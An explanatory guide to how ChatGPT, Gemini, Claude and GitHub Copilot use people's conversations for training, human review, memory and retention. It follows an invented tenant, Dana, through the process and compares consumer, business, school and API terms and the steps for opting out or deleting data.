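# How consumer AI services use conversations to improve their models, and what human reviewers do

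## How a conversation becomes training data

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are chat assistants. A person types a request, and a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from an enormous amount of text, writes the answer. Each company logs the conversations people have with its assistant and trains later models on some of them. This is usually called model improvement, a term that also covers testing and correcting models.

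A model does not change while someone is talking to it. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that interprets them. Only training changes these numbers, so a conversation can affect the model only if the provider later copies it from the log into a dataset and trains on that dataset. The three companies describe this process piecemeal across privacy notices, help pages and technical documents, so the order of steps below is partly a reconstruction.

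Dana, an invented user, rents a flat and has a personal account with one of the assistants. She uploads her landlord's letter announcing a rent increase and asks for a polite reply. The assistant's first draft accepts the increase from next month. Dana replies that the letter gives June as the end of the fixed term and that the rent cannot rise before then. The assistant writes a second draft that makes this point, and Dana copies it and closes the window.

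### From the log to a later model

The provider first stores the exchange. The log now holds Dana's two messages, the letter, both drafts and many technical details. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in October 2026, lists unusually many such details, including the type of device and browser, crash reports, the user's general location and the steps of the model's "thinking". Much of this storage has nothing to do with training. For example, the assistant needed a record of the first draft to correct it.

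Next comes a check of eligibility, which turns on the type of account, the user's settings and the kind of chat. Had Dana used an account from her employer, the conversation would normally drop out here; Google, for one, tells its business customers that it does not train on their content outside their own organisation without permission. On her personal account the answer depends on the provider:

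- OpenAI may train on conversations from its services for individuals unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a page dated 13 March 2026.
- Google may do so while a setting called Keep activity is on.
- Anthropic names three routes in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026): the user has allowed it, the conversation has drawn a safety flag, or the user has joined a scheme such as the company's Trusted Tester Program.

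All three keep temporary chats out of ordinary training.

If the conversation passes, the provider filters it. OpenAI says that it reduces the amount of personal information in its datasets before training, and that it removes duplicates so that a model is less likely to repeat its training data. Dana's letter contains her landlord's name, two addresses and perhaps a bank account number. A filter might blank these out or discard the whole letter. A filter for duplicates might also discard it if hundreds of other tenants have uploaded letters based on the same template. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the report published with those models, mentions deduplication and classification among the methods for cleaning training data in general, but does not describe how Anthropic filters chats.

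The remaining conversations are far more than people could read, so the provider has to sample them. Google says that human reviewers look at "a subset of chats" but doesn't say how large the subset is or how it chooses the chats. A random sample would show how the assistant usually performs. Sampling conversations in which the user objected to an answer would turn up more mistakes, and Dana's would be a good candidate.

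A person may then label the conversation. Google's reviewers judge whether an answer was low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Here, a reviewer might mark down the first draft for missing the June date and write a reply that gets it right. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. Anthropic says in its system card that it hires workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but it does not say there whether those workers see users' conversations or only material written for the purpose. Human labelling is optional in principle, because Dana's correction already indicates what was wrong and a provider can have software do the sorting.

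In the last step, the company uses the conversation to train a different model from the one Dana spoke to. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) says that the company trains each new generation of models from scratch on a new dataset. The new model can come out soon after the data is collected. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by European law, says that the company collected some of the training data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model went on the European market. That date covers all kinds of data, so it does not show that chats from August were included.

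### What a provider can do with the conversation

Training a model takes several stages, and a conversation plays a different part in each.

Pretraining is the first stage and uses by far the most text. The model reads trillions of words and practises predicting the next one. OpenAI gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Dana's chat would be one more piece of text, from which the model might learn a tiny amount about how tenants write to landlords. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text for GPT-6 Astra, so a 2,000-token chat would make up less than one part in five billion. OpenAI does not say in its summary whether it uses chats at this stage or only later.

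After pretraining, the model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Dana's letter and request would be the question, and the reviewer's rewritten reply the answer. Google says it uses its reviewers' suggestions to help its models "respond better in future", which is consistent with supervised fine-tuning, although Google does not name the method.

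The two drafts can also serve as preference data. A provider can use many pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one to train a reward model, which predicts how good people would find an answer it has not seen before. Dana has in effect supplied such a pair, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the assistant had her correction only when it wrote the second draft. A careful provider would have someone compare two answers to the same request.

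For reinforcement learning, the provider can keep only the letter and her request, without the assistant's original drafts. It has a new model write many replies, scores each with the reward model, and adjusts the new model's weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026), the same kind of European disclosure, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the model's training text. Anthropic does not say how much of this came from users rather than paid workers or software.

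A provider can also keep the conversation out of training and use it as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes safety tests with conversations "representative of challenging examples from production data", where "production" means the live service. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates are therefore a poor guide to average use. Developers choose between versions of a model partly on such scores, so a test conversation can influence the final model even though it never changes a weight.

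Finally, conversations can train safety classifiers, separate models that sort messages into harmless ones and ones that may break the rules. Classifiers need examples of both kinds, and an irritated but lawful exchange about rent is a useful example of a message they should let through. When Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats, one reason it gave in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) was that the data would make its detection systems more accurate and less likely to flag innocent conversations. It also expected the data to improve coding, analysis and reasoning.

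### What counts as conversation data

Dana might think of "the conversation" as the words she typed. The providers mean more than that. Taking Google's and Anthropic's descriptions together, conversation data can include:

- typed and spoken requests, and whatever the assistant produced in return, including code and images;
- files, photos, videos, screens and web pages that the user shares;
- recordings and transcripts of voice chats;
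- standing instructions, such as a preferred writing style;
- ratings and other feedback;
- material that the assistant fetched from other services, under rules that differ between providers;
- technical records of the exchange;
- in Google's case, chats that the user has imported from another company's assistant.

Two of these can surprise a user. Anthropic may use "the entire related conversation", so if Dana had asked about a rash earlier in the same chat, Anthropic could use that as well as the rent letter. Google treats imported chats like any others, including for training. If Dana imported a conversation from a service where she had switched training off, Google's rules would then apply to it.

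The providers differ most in how they treat material other than typed text. The table lists the rules for a personal account whose settings permit training. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the entries on voice and video come from the training summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. These are weaker evidence than a rule because they record what kinds of user data went into those two models.

| Material | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
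|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files and images | May train on users' "content"; no separate rule for uploads | May train on them; source files in notebooks are an exception | May use the conversation "along with any content" |
| Voice and video | User data for GPT-6 Astra included audio and video | May train on transcripts; leaves out recordings unless the user turns on a further setting or sends feedback | User data for Claude Opus 5 was text only |
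| Content from connected services | No separate rule on the same page | May use it to improve Gemini | Leaves out the raw content |
| Text the user pastes from those services | Same as any other message | Same as any other message | May use it |

Suppose Dana uses Claude and keeps the landlord's letter in Google Drive, an online file store. Anthropic may train on the letter's text if she pastes it into the chat, but not on the raw file if she connects Drive to Claude and lets it find the letter. The exclusion for the raw file does not necessarily cover Claude's reply, which is part of the conversation and will probably quote the letter or restate its terms. Anthropic's page does not expressly address that case, but nothing in it exempts a reply because of where its facts came from.

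With Gemini, the route matters less. Google says that it uses information from connected apps both to provide Gemini and to improve it. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* also warns that when people with personal accounts choose to share their Workspace data (email, documents and calendar) with Gemini, Google may use that data to train models. If Dana uses the upload button to share a Google Photos picture of the letter while Keep activity is on, Google may also use the picture with the help of human reviewers.

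If Dana read the letter aloud in Gemini Live, the spoken version of the assistant, Google would by default use the transcript for training but not the recording. This would keep her voice and anything the camera captured out of training, but not the contents of the letter. If a user turns on the setting that allows training on recordings, it also applies to audio and video already stored in the account's activity.

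Google also makes several smaller exceptions. It does not train on the audio or transcripts of calls that Gemini makes on a user's behalf, such as to book a table. It does not train its generative models on the face and voice recordings used for a user's avatar, except to deal with abuse or harm. Files that a user adds to a notebook as sources are "not used directly" for training, but chats about those files can be. However, when Gemini operates an Android app for someone, it takes screenshots of whatever the app displays. If Keep activity is on, trained reviewers look at these screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services.

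### Memory, statistics and advertising

The log that feeds training has at least four other uses, and the controls for them are not the same.

The first use of a conversation is to answer the user. Even with Keep activity off, Google holds a chat for 72 hours and uses the last 24 hours of it as context for its replies. No setting can remove this use entirely, because an assistant has to keep some of a conversation to follow it from one message to the next.

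Memory is the feature people most easily confuse with training. An assistant with memory keeps notes on a user, or looks through that user's earlier chats, and adds what it finds to the model's input in a new conversation. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas training changes them for everyone who will use the new model and is not meant to keep records on individual users.

Turning off Memory in Gemini stops it from using past chats to personalise answers, but Google may still train on those chats if Keep activity is on. Suppose Dana turns Memory off because she doesn't want Gemini to bring up her landlord. A month later she asks about mould in the bathroom, and the answer doesn't mention her rent dispute. The earlier chat is still in her saved activity, though it looks to her as if it has gone. Because Keep activity is a separate setting and is still on, Google may sample the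 chat, show it to a reviewer and train on it.

Turning off Google's Keep activity setting to stop training presumably also leaves Memory with nothing new to draw on, because Memory uses chats in the user's saved activity, and chats that take place while the setting is off are not saved there. A temporary chat avoids both training and Memory. OpenAI describes three separate effects of its own version, Temporary Chat: the conversation stays out of the user's history, neither uses nor creates memories, and is not used for training.

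Providers also collect usage statistics. Google produces metrics on how people use Gemini and keeps some records, such as how often a person uses it, until that person deletes their Google account. Collecting these statistics need not involve anyone reading Dana's letter. But users could easily miss that the Gemini settings do not control Google's processing of chats "to create anonymised data to improve Google services". Turning Keep activity off therefore stops Google from training on new chats themselves, unless the user sends feedback, but does not stop this other processing. Google does not explain in the notice what the anonymised data consists of, so it is hard to judge how much the exception matters.

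Google says that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users clearly if that changes. But if a user puts a product in the Google shopping basket from within Gemini, the order data goes to Google Wallet, where Google may use it for ads depending on the user's settings. OpenAI says that it does not use training data to build profiles of individuals or to personalise ads to them. That statement covers only the training dataset. A user who wants to know what OpenAI may do with the same conversation while it is still in the log has to look up the advertising rules separately.

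### What the companies disclose about user data in training

System cards, the documents companies publish with each model, differ in how clearly they state whether users' chats were used for training. Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists public information from the internet, "public and private datasets", and synthetic data, which other models generated. Users' chats could fall under private datasets, but the card doesn't mention them. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published two days later, refers only to "diverse datasets", which the company filtered partly to reduce personal information. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* names user data as a source, including both data from users of Google's products and users' interactions with the model.

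The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, researchers' March 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, criticized OpenAI, Google and xAI for still not having published one. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and all three companies discussed here have now produced at least one summary.

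In the form's section on user data, providers state whether they trained the model on people's interactions with it and whether they trained it on data from their other services. Anthropic answered yes to both for Claude Opus 5. It said it may use chats and coding sessions when a user sends feedback or otherwise gives permission, and may also include data from its employees' use of unreleased versions. OpenAI answered no to the first question for GPT-6 Astra and yes to the second, naming ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

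OpenAI's "no" probably reflects timing and is not a denial that it trains on chats. OpenAI completed the form the day before the model went on the European market, when the public had been talking to ChatGPT through earlier models and had had little or no chance to talk to this one. Anthropic also completed its form at release but answered yes, perhaps because it counted its employees' use. The second question is the one that matters for someone in Dana's position, and both companies answered it the same way. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, likewise says that the company trains models on data from users of its products, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps".

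None of these documents gives the amount of user conversation data used in training. On the European form, providers report the total size of the training data in very broad bands, the highest for text being anything over 10 trillion tokens, and there is no field for the share that came from users. Readers cannot tell whether a model was trained on a thousand conversations or a billion, or at which stage they were used. The stage matters as much as the number, because later stages use far less data and a single example can have more effect there than in pretraining.

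Researchers who grade the summaries are generally unimpressed with them. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index of the summaries for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, grades each one from A+ to F on transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5's a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro's a C+ and a C. The grades apply to each summary as a whole, including its treatment of web pages and licensed material. The researchers also listed 46 other models that they believe need a summary but for which they could find none, including several from these three companies.

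## Consumer accounts and business accounts

Dana's chat about her rent was eligible for training because she used a personal account. Paying a monthly subscription for a better model would not have changed that, because eligibility depends on the contract that governs the account. Someone who signs up as an individual accepts the provider's terms for individuals and gets a consumer account, whether free or paid. A company that buys accounts for its staff gets business accounts under commercial terms. A developer who connects an app to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, usually gets a business account under commercial terms too.

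Whether a conversation counts as consumer or business depends on the account, not the subject. A chief executive who discusses a secret merger on a personal account is having a consumer conversation, and an employee who asks the company's assistant for a recipe is having a business one.

In its agreement with business customers, OpenAI promises not to use their content to develop or improve its services unless they agree. It may still use the content to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. The agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, it covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT for Clinicians, but not consumer services.

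### The defaults in 2026

The table shows whether each provider may train on conversations by default.

| Type of account | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft (GitHub Copilot only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free plan | Yes | Yes, if the user's setting permits it | Yes, while Keep activity is on | Yes |
| Paid individual plan | Yes | Same as free (Pro, Max) | Same as free (Google AI plans) | Yes (Pro, Pro+) |
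| Team or enterprise plan | No | No | No | No |
| API | No | No | Paid use: no. Unpaid use: yes, except in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK | Not part of Copilot's plans |
| Date of the rule | 13 March 2026 | Help pages current in 2026 | Consumer: 13 October 2026. Business: 6 October 2026. API: 23 March 2026 | 24 April 2026 |

Anthropic says it trains on consumer chats if the user allows it. Terms.Law, a site that compares providers' contracts, describes the same rule as "on unless you turn it off". GitHub, which Microsoft owns, makes Copilot, an assistant that suggests and edits code. Microsoft's general chat assistant and office software have their own terms, so the last column does not apply to them.

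A "no" in the table means that the provider does not train on the data by default. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make an exception for customers who give permission. Providers still run safety checks on business traffic.

### Why businesses get a different default

European data protection law is part of the reason. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. If a dental clinic uses Claude to draft letters to its patients, the clinic is the controller and Anthropic is the processor. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), part of its commercial contract, limits Anthropic to providing and maintaining the service in line with the clinic's instructions. Anthropic must also delete the data within 30 days of the contract's end, with exceptions such as legal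 duties and the prevention of harmful use. OpenAI (2025) has its own addendum, which customers in the EEA or Switzerland sign with its Irish company.

If Anthropic trained a general model on the clinic's letters, it would be using them for its own purpose, and the GDPR would treat it as a controller for that use rather than a processor. Anthropic would then need its own legal grounds for using the dental records of people it has never dealt with. Not training on the letters avoids this problem. Dana's personal account involves no clinic, so the provider is itself the controller and relies on its own legal grounds.

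The law is at most part of the explanation. The GDPR protects personal data, and an unpublished chemical formula usually contains none, yet the providers' promises cover it too. Businesses also want to protect their trade secrets. Google says that one of the most common questions from its business, education and public sector customers is how it keeps confidential prompts from resurfacing with their competitors. A large customer can switch providers if it dislikes the answer, and it can ask for more than a promise. Anthropic's addendum gives business customers the right to audit its controls at their own expense, which no provider offers Dana.

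Providers also compete on these terms. Google lists its many security certifications and claims that no rival AI product for office work has matched them. This is sales material, so it is better evidence of what Google thinks buyers want than of how the company arrived at the policy.

Even under a business contract, the provider can be the controller of personal data rather than a processor. GitHub, for example, is by default the controller of personal data for software that is still in testing, and the customer becomes the controller only when the software reaches a later stage of development. A company that lets its staff try early versions of new features therefore has to check the terms for each one.

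### When a business shares its data on purpose

Some businesses give up the default because the provider offers them something in return. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes three kinds of data that an organisation using the API can choose to share:

- feedback on answers, together with the conversation up to that point;
- evaluation and fine-tuning data, meaning the tests and training examples with which the organisation checks or adapts a model;
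- the ordinary inputs and outputs of its apps.

All three are off by default. An organisation that shares evaluations can run up to seven a week for free. Some organisations that share inputs and outputs get up to 1 million free tokens a day on the larger models and 10 million on the smaller ones. Organisations in OpenAI's lowest usage tiers get a quarter of that. A million tokens a day is roughly 500 conversations the length of Dana's, so the offer could cover most of a small app's running costs.

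Only an owner of the organisation's account can switch sharing on, and the decision covers everyone whose messages pass through the account. For example, the owner at a company that runs a homework app on OpenAI's API might turn on sharing for all projects to save money. OpenAI could then train on what the pupils type, and the pupils would have no OpenAI account in which to object. OpenAI relies on the company to get any necessary permissions, and the company confirms by sharing that it has them. OpenAI also asks the company to leave out sensitive, confidential or proprietary information, which is hard to guarantee when children are typing. The owner could reduce the risk by sharing only selected projects, such as one that staff use for testing.

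OpenAI does not offer input and output sharing to Enterprise customers or to customers with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which it does not store their data. Anthropic has a separate program, the Development Partner Program, for business customers who agree to let it train on their data.

Employees can also share data without an administrator's approval. If someone on a Claude business account clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation and may train on it, unless the organisation's owner has disabled the button. Google uses business customers' feedback to fix bugs and improve safety features, but not to train the generative models behind its Workspace services.

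### GitHub Copilot's change in 2026

Coding assistants are a good test of the distinction between consumer and business accounts, because hobbyists and professionals use the same programs for much the same work. In Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026), a developer recalls that GitHub used to rule out training on data from any plan.

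That ended with GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), published on 25 March. From 24 April, GitHub would train on interactions from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. The change did not apply to Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise. Users who had already opted out of GitHub collecting this data for product improvement did not have to opt out again. The new terms of service are effective from 27 April, and Terms.Law has since found that GitHub's list of affected plans also includes Max, another individual plan.

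Besides questions and answers, GitHub may collect the code around the user's cursor, comments and documentation, file names, the structure of the repository (where a project's files are kept) and the suggestions the user accepts or edits. It may share all this with Microsoft, but not with outside AI companies for their own training.

GitHub says that it does not train on private repositories "at rest", but it may train on code from them that Copilot receives. If a freelancer keeps a client's payment system in a private repository and asks Copilot to fix one function, GitHub may train on the code Copilot receives for that request, but not on files that nobody has opened. Over a year of daily use, a large part of the system may pass through Copilot. Opting out stops GitHub from training on code from later requests. It does not affect a separate licence in GitHub's terms, under which GitHub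 and Microsoft may train on code that users post in public repositories.

GitHub's stated reason is that training on real use improves its models. It had already trained on the interactions of Microsoft employees, and reports that developers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in multiple languages. It gives no figures, and a developer can accept a suggestion that contains a bug. The earlier data, too, came from a business that had chosen to share its own employees' work.

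With the change, GitHub adopted the same division between consumer and business accounts as the chat assistants. The clause that permits training applies only to individual licences, and customers with a corporate agreement fall under that agreement instead. GitHub does not show the training setting to people on Business or Enterprise plans, so a developer who can't find it probably has a business licence. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, its coding tool, applying consumer rules to a programmer signed in with a Max plan but not to one using an employer's Claude for Work account.

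GitHub says it does not train on interactions from "enterprise-owned repositories", which should protect an employer whose staff use personal Copilot plans in those repositories. However, the clause in the terms that permits training does not mention this exception, and an employer whose code is stored elsewhere can't rely on it.

### Work on personal accounts, and private life on work accounts

Suppose Dana works for an accountancy firm and pastes a client's accounts into her personal AI assistant to get a summary. Her firm may have a business contract with the same provider, but that contract does not cover this chat. The provider may train on the accounts and show them to a human reviewer, as it could with her rent letter. The firm has lost control of data it promised to keep confidential, and if the accounts contain personal data, it may also have a problem under data protection law.

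Employers can restrict the use of personal accounts for work. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows staff to use Copilot on university code only through licences the university manages, unless they have turned training off on a personal plan and obtained written approval in advance. Even with training off, a consumer account differs from a business one because the employer has no contract with the provider for it, and no right to audit it or have its data deleted.

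The opposite mistake is to use a work account for private matters. If Dana had asked about her rent on her firm's Claude account, Anthropic would not have trained on the chat by default, but her employer could have read it. Anthropic lets business customers view and export their users' conversations, and its *Service Specific Terms* require employers to tell users that they have this access. This may not matter much to a tenant with an awkward landlord, but an employee asking whether a dismissal would be legal is worse off if the employer reads the chat than if an anonymous contractor does.

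According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, an analysis of Anthropic's consumer terms, Anthropic can link a personal account opened with a work email address to the employer's enterprise account, and the employer may then monitor and control the personal account. If the employer is responsible for telling the employee, Anthropic may not send a separate notice. Dana would do better to register with a personal email address.

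### School accounts

A school account normally works like a business account, with the school in the employer's place. Google's rules for business customers also cover education, so Google does not train on a pupil's chats or show them to reviewers without permission. The school's administrators decide whether the Gemini app keeps conversations, and can set it to delete them automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months. Under Anthropic's terms for American schools, the company "may not train models on Customer Content". If a pupil switches to a personal account, consumer rules apply, even for schoolwork.

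Teachers who sign up by themselves do not fit clearly into either category. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) are an agreement with the individual teacher, separate from both its consumer and business terms. However, OpenAI (2026) lists ChatGPT for Teachers among the products on which it does not train by default. A teacher can therefore have the same default as a business customer without a business contract, but has to check the terms for the particular product to know this.

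### The unpaid Gemini API

Google's API is the clearest case in which payment determines whether a company uses content to improve its products. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) say that the service is for professional or business use, not consumer use. Google still uses content from unpaid use to improve its products and models, and human reviewers may read and annotate that content after Google has disconnected it from the developer's account. Google does not use prompts and answers from paid use to improve its products, but it keeps them for a limited time to detect abuse and meet legal requirements.

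An API request counts as paid only if it goes through a project with an active billing account. A developer with two projects, one of them without billing, could accidentally let Google train on part of an app's traffic. Use of Google AI Studio, a website for trying out the models, counts as paid if the developer's account has access to any project with active billing, even when that use is free.

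In the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, Google applies its paid data terms to free use too. It also requires developers to use the paid service for any app they offer to people there. Elsewhere, someone chatting with a hobbyist's free app may be giving Google training data without knowing that Google is involved. Google tells developers not to submit personal information through the unpaid service, but a developer can hardly stop users from typing it.

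### Whether privacy has become something one pays for

The unpaid API is good evidence for the complaint that privacy is now a paid extra. OpenAI's free tokens also support it, since an organisation that doesn't share its data pays full price. The ban on training in an older version of Anthropic's commercial terms covered only content from "paid Services". The current wording, as Terms.Law reports it, doesn't include that limit.

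Paying for an ordinary chat account usually doesn't give users more protection from having their conversations used for training. Claude Max and Copilot Pro+ subscribers have the same default setting as free users. Opting out is free, and GitHub says users who opt out keep all of Copilot's features. Europeans who use the Gemini API without paying get the same protection as paying users because of where they live.

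A business's main advantage is that it doesn't have to change any settings. Dana has to know that the setting exists, find it, and remember that each provider has its own, whereas her employer gets the same result by signing the standard contract. The employer also gets audit rights and a deadline for deletion, which Dana can't get by changing a setting or buying a more expensive personal plan. This difference comes more from bargaining power than from price, though the two often go together.

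Dana could get the business default for herself by opening an API account with OpenAI and paying for each request. Her messages about the rent dispute would then fall under commercial terms. She would also need a chat program and would have to trust whoever made it.

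## Opting out, deleting and how long chats are kept

Dana can limit what a provider does with her chats about her rent dispute even without an API account. On her personal account, she can opt out of training, use a temporary chat, delete a chat or close the account. These options do different things. Opting out of training may leave years of chats in storage. The provider may also still train on a user's new chats after she deletes all her old ones.

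### Opting out of training

An opt-out is an instruction not to train on the user's future conversations. ChatGPT's switch is "Improve the model for everyone", under Data controls in the settings. It is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a help page current in November 2026. If a user turns it off while signed in, the choice applies on both the web and their phone, but if they are signed out, it applies only in that browser. Users can also send a "do not train on my content" request through OpenAI's privacy portal.

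Some parts of ChatGPT have their own rules. Voice mode has a separate control for training. Codex has a setting called "Include environments" for extra material from the coding environments it works in. Neither the main switch nor the portal changes this setting. OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, even if the user has opted out. OpenAI says this helps strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, the whole conversation becomes eligible for training again. Conversations flagged for safety can also follow different rules.

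The ChatGPT opt-out applies only to new conversations. Notebookcheck's article *ChatGPT* reports that the help pages, checked in August 2026, contained no statement about whether opting out affects earlier chats. If Dana asked about her rent in June and opted out in July, OpenAI may still train on the June chat. OpenAI's wording also leaves it unclear whether a message she adds to that chat in August counts as new.

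When a user turns training off, Anthropic also excludes that user's stored chats from future training runs, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Training that has already started still uses them, and finished models aren't changed, because a company can't simply remove one chat from a trained model.

Google's Keep activity setting controls both history and training, so Gemini users, unlike ChatGPT users, can keep their chat history only if they let Google train on it. If they turn the setting off, Gemini also loses access to some connected services, including Google Workspace, and they can't use Gemini Spark, a feature that carries out tasks in a remote browser. Earlier chats stay in the account until they expire or the user deletes them.

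Google may make anonymised data from chats even when Keep activity is off, because its Gemini settings do not control this. People with a legal right to object to the use of their personal data, which the GDPR gives in some circumstances, can send Google a request through its help centre, but Google may not grant it.

### Temporary chats

A temporary chat keeps one conversation out of training and the user's history, whatever the account's training setting. The user has to choose it before typing anything, so it can't protect a conversation that has already unexpectedly turned to private matters.

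ChatGPT users can also choose between personalised and unpersonalised temporary chats. A personalised chat can draw on existing memories and standing instructions, so ChatGPT might mention Dana's landlord, but the chat won't add new memories. OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user connects to an outside service through a custom version of ChatGPT, that service may keep the data it receives for longer.

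According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, saving a temporary chat turns it into an ordinary chat, which follows the account's training setting from then on. Suppose Dana uploads her landlord's letter to a temporary chat about her rent dispute, then saves the chat to keep the draft reply. If she has never opted out of training, OpenAI may train on the chat. ChatGPT may also save the letter to her file library.

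Anthropic calls its temporary chats incognito chats and keeps them for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. In the newest version of Claude, they lack some features, such as creating files and running code. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, unless the user sends feedback about one.

### Deleting a chat

Deleting a chat removes it from the user's history immediately and from the provider's systems later. OpenAI schedules a deleted chat for permanent removal within 30 days and can't restore it in the meantime. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a chat longer if it has a security or legal obligation to do so, or if it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the user's account.

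The exception for de-identified chats may well cover a chat that OpenAI has already prepared for a training dataset. OpenAI doesn't say when it de-identifies chats or how many, so Dana can't know whether deleting hers will remove every copy.

Other things can survive in ChatGPT even when the deletion works as intended:

- Files that ChatGPT has saved to the user's library stay there until the user deletes them separately. Dana could delete the whole conversation and still have the letter on her account.
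- Files in a project stay until the user deletes the file or the project.
- In ChatGPT's older memory system, a saved memory outlives the chat it came from, as Notebookcheck points out.

Archiving a chat only tidies the list of conversations. OpenAI keeps an archived chat for as long as any other chat and may train on it if the account's setting allows it.

Anthropic also removes deleted chats from its storage within 30 days and promises not to use them for future training. A Claude user who has allowed training but regrets one chat therefore only has to delete it, as long as Anthropic has not already trained on it. A ChatGPT user in the same position has to delete the old chat and opt out for the future.

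If a human reviewer has seen a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, along with related data such as the user's language, device type and location. Google has disconnected reviewed chats from the user's account, so it does not delete them when the user deletes their activity. If a reviewer reads Dana's rent conversation on Monday and she deletes it from her account on Tuesday, Google still has the reviewed copy.

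### Closing an account

Closing an account amounts to deleting everything on it at once and ending the contract with the provider. At OpenAI, closure is permanent, ends access to both ChatGPT and the API, and affects the data and subscriptions tied to the account. OpenAI schedules the chats for deletion within 30 days but may keep them longer if the law or security requires it. After those 30 days, the user can open a new account with the same email address. The training switch would presumably be on again, since it is on by default.

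Gemini runs on a person's Google account, so there is no separate Gemini account to close. Few people would close their Google account to delete a chat, since it may also hold years of email and photos. Closing the account would also remove Google's usage records, but probably not chats that reviewers have seen, because Google no longer knows whose they are.

### How the providers' rules compare

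The table gives the rules for personal accounts. The entries for Meta AI and Microsoft's general chat assistant, Copilot, are older than the rest and may be out of date. They come from *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which studied company policies as of May 2025.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Meta AI | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training by default | Yes | Yes, unless the user turns the setting off | Yes, while Keep activity is on | Yes | Yes |
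| Name of the switch | Improve the model for everyone | Model Improvement | Keep activity | No clear way to opt out | Opt-out available; name not given in the study |
| Ordinary chats, training on | Kept until the user deletes them | Up to 5 years, de-identified | 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Some kept indefinitely | Deleted periodically |
| Ordinary chats, training off | Kept until the user deletes them | 30 days | 72 hours | No separate rule in the study | No separate rule in the study |
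| Temporary chats | No training; up to 30 days | No training; 30 days by default | No training; 72 hours | Not covered by the study | Not covered by the study |
| Date of the rule | November 2026 | August 2025, and help pages current in 2026 | July 2026 | May 2025 | May 2025 |

Anthropic and Google keep chats for less time if a user opts out of training, but OpenAI does not. If Dana opts out in ChatGPT and never deletes anything, OpenAI could still have her landlord's letter in ten years. OpenAI would not train on chats she had after opting out, but a hacker could steal them and a court could demand them.

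The 30-day figure for Claude may apply only to copies in Anthropic's back-end storage. It can't mean that every saved chat disappears after a month, because Anthropic also tells consumers that their conversations remain available in their history. A user who wants to be sure that an old chat is gone should delete it.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on a consumer's Claude chats only if the user had explicitly allowed it, apart from exceptions such as feedback. *Opt-out required*, from the German technology site heise online, notes that this had distinguished the company from its competitors.

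In August 2025 Anthropic announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans. Business, government and education customers and users of the API kept their existing terms. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms, Wheeler (2025) compared Anthropic's old and new privacy policies. The new policy allowed Anthropic to train on users' chats unless they opted out, whereas the old one allowed it only if they opted in.

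New users chose at sign-up whether to allow training. Existing users saw a pop-up window with the new terms and the training setting, which was on by default, so anyone who accepted without changing it allowed training. Anthropic first set a deadline of 28 September 2025, then moved it to 8 October. After that date, users had to make a selection to continue using Claude. They could change it later in their privacy settings.

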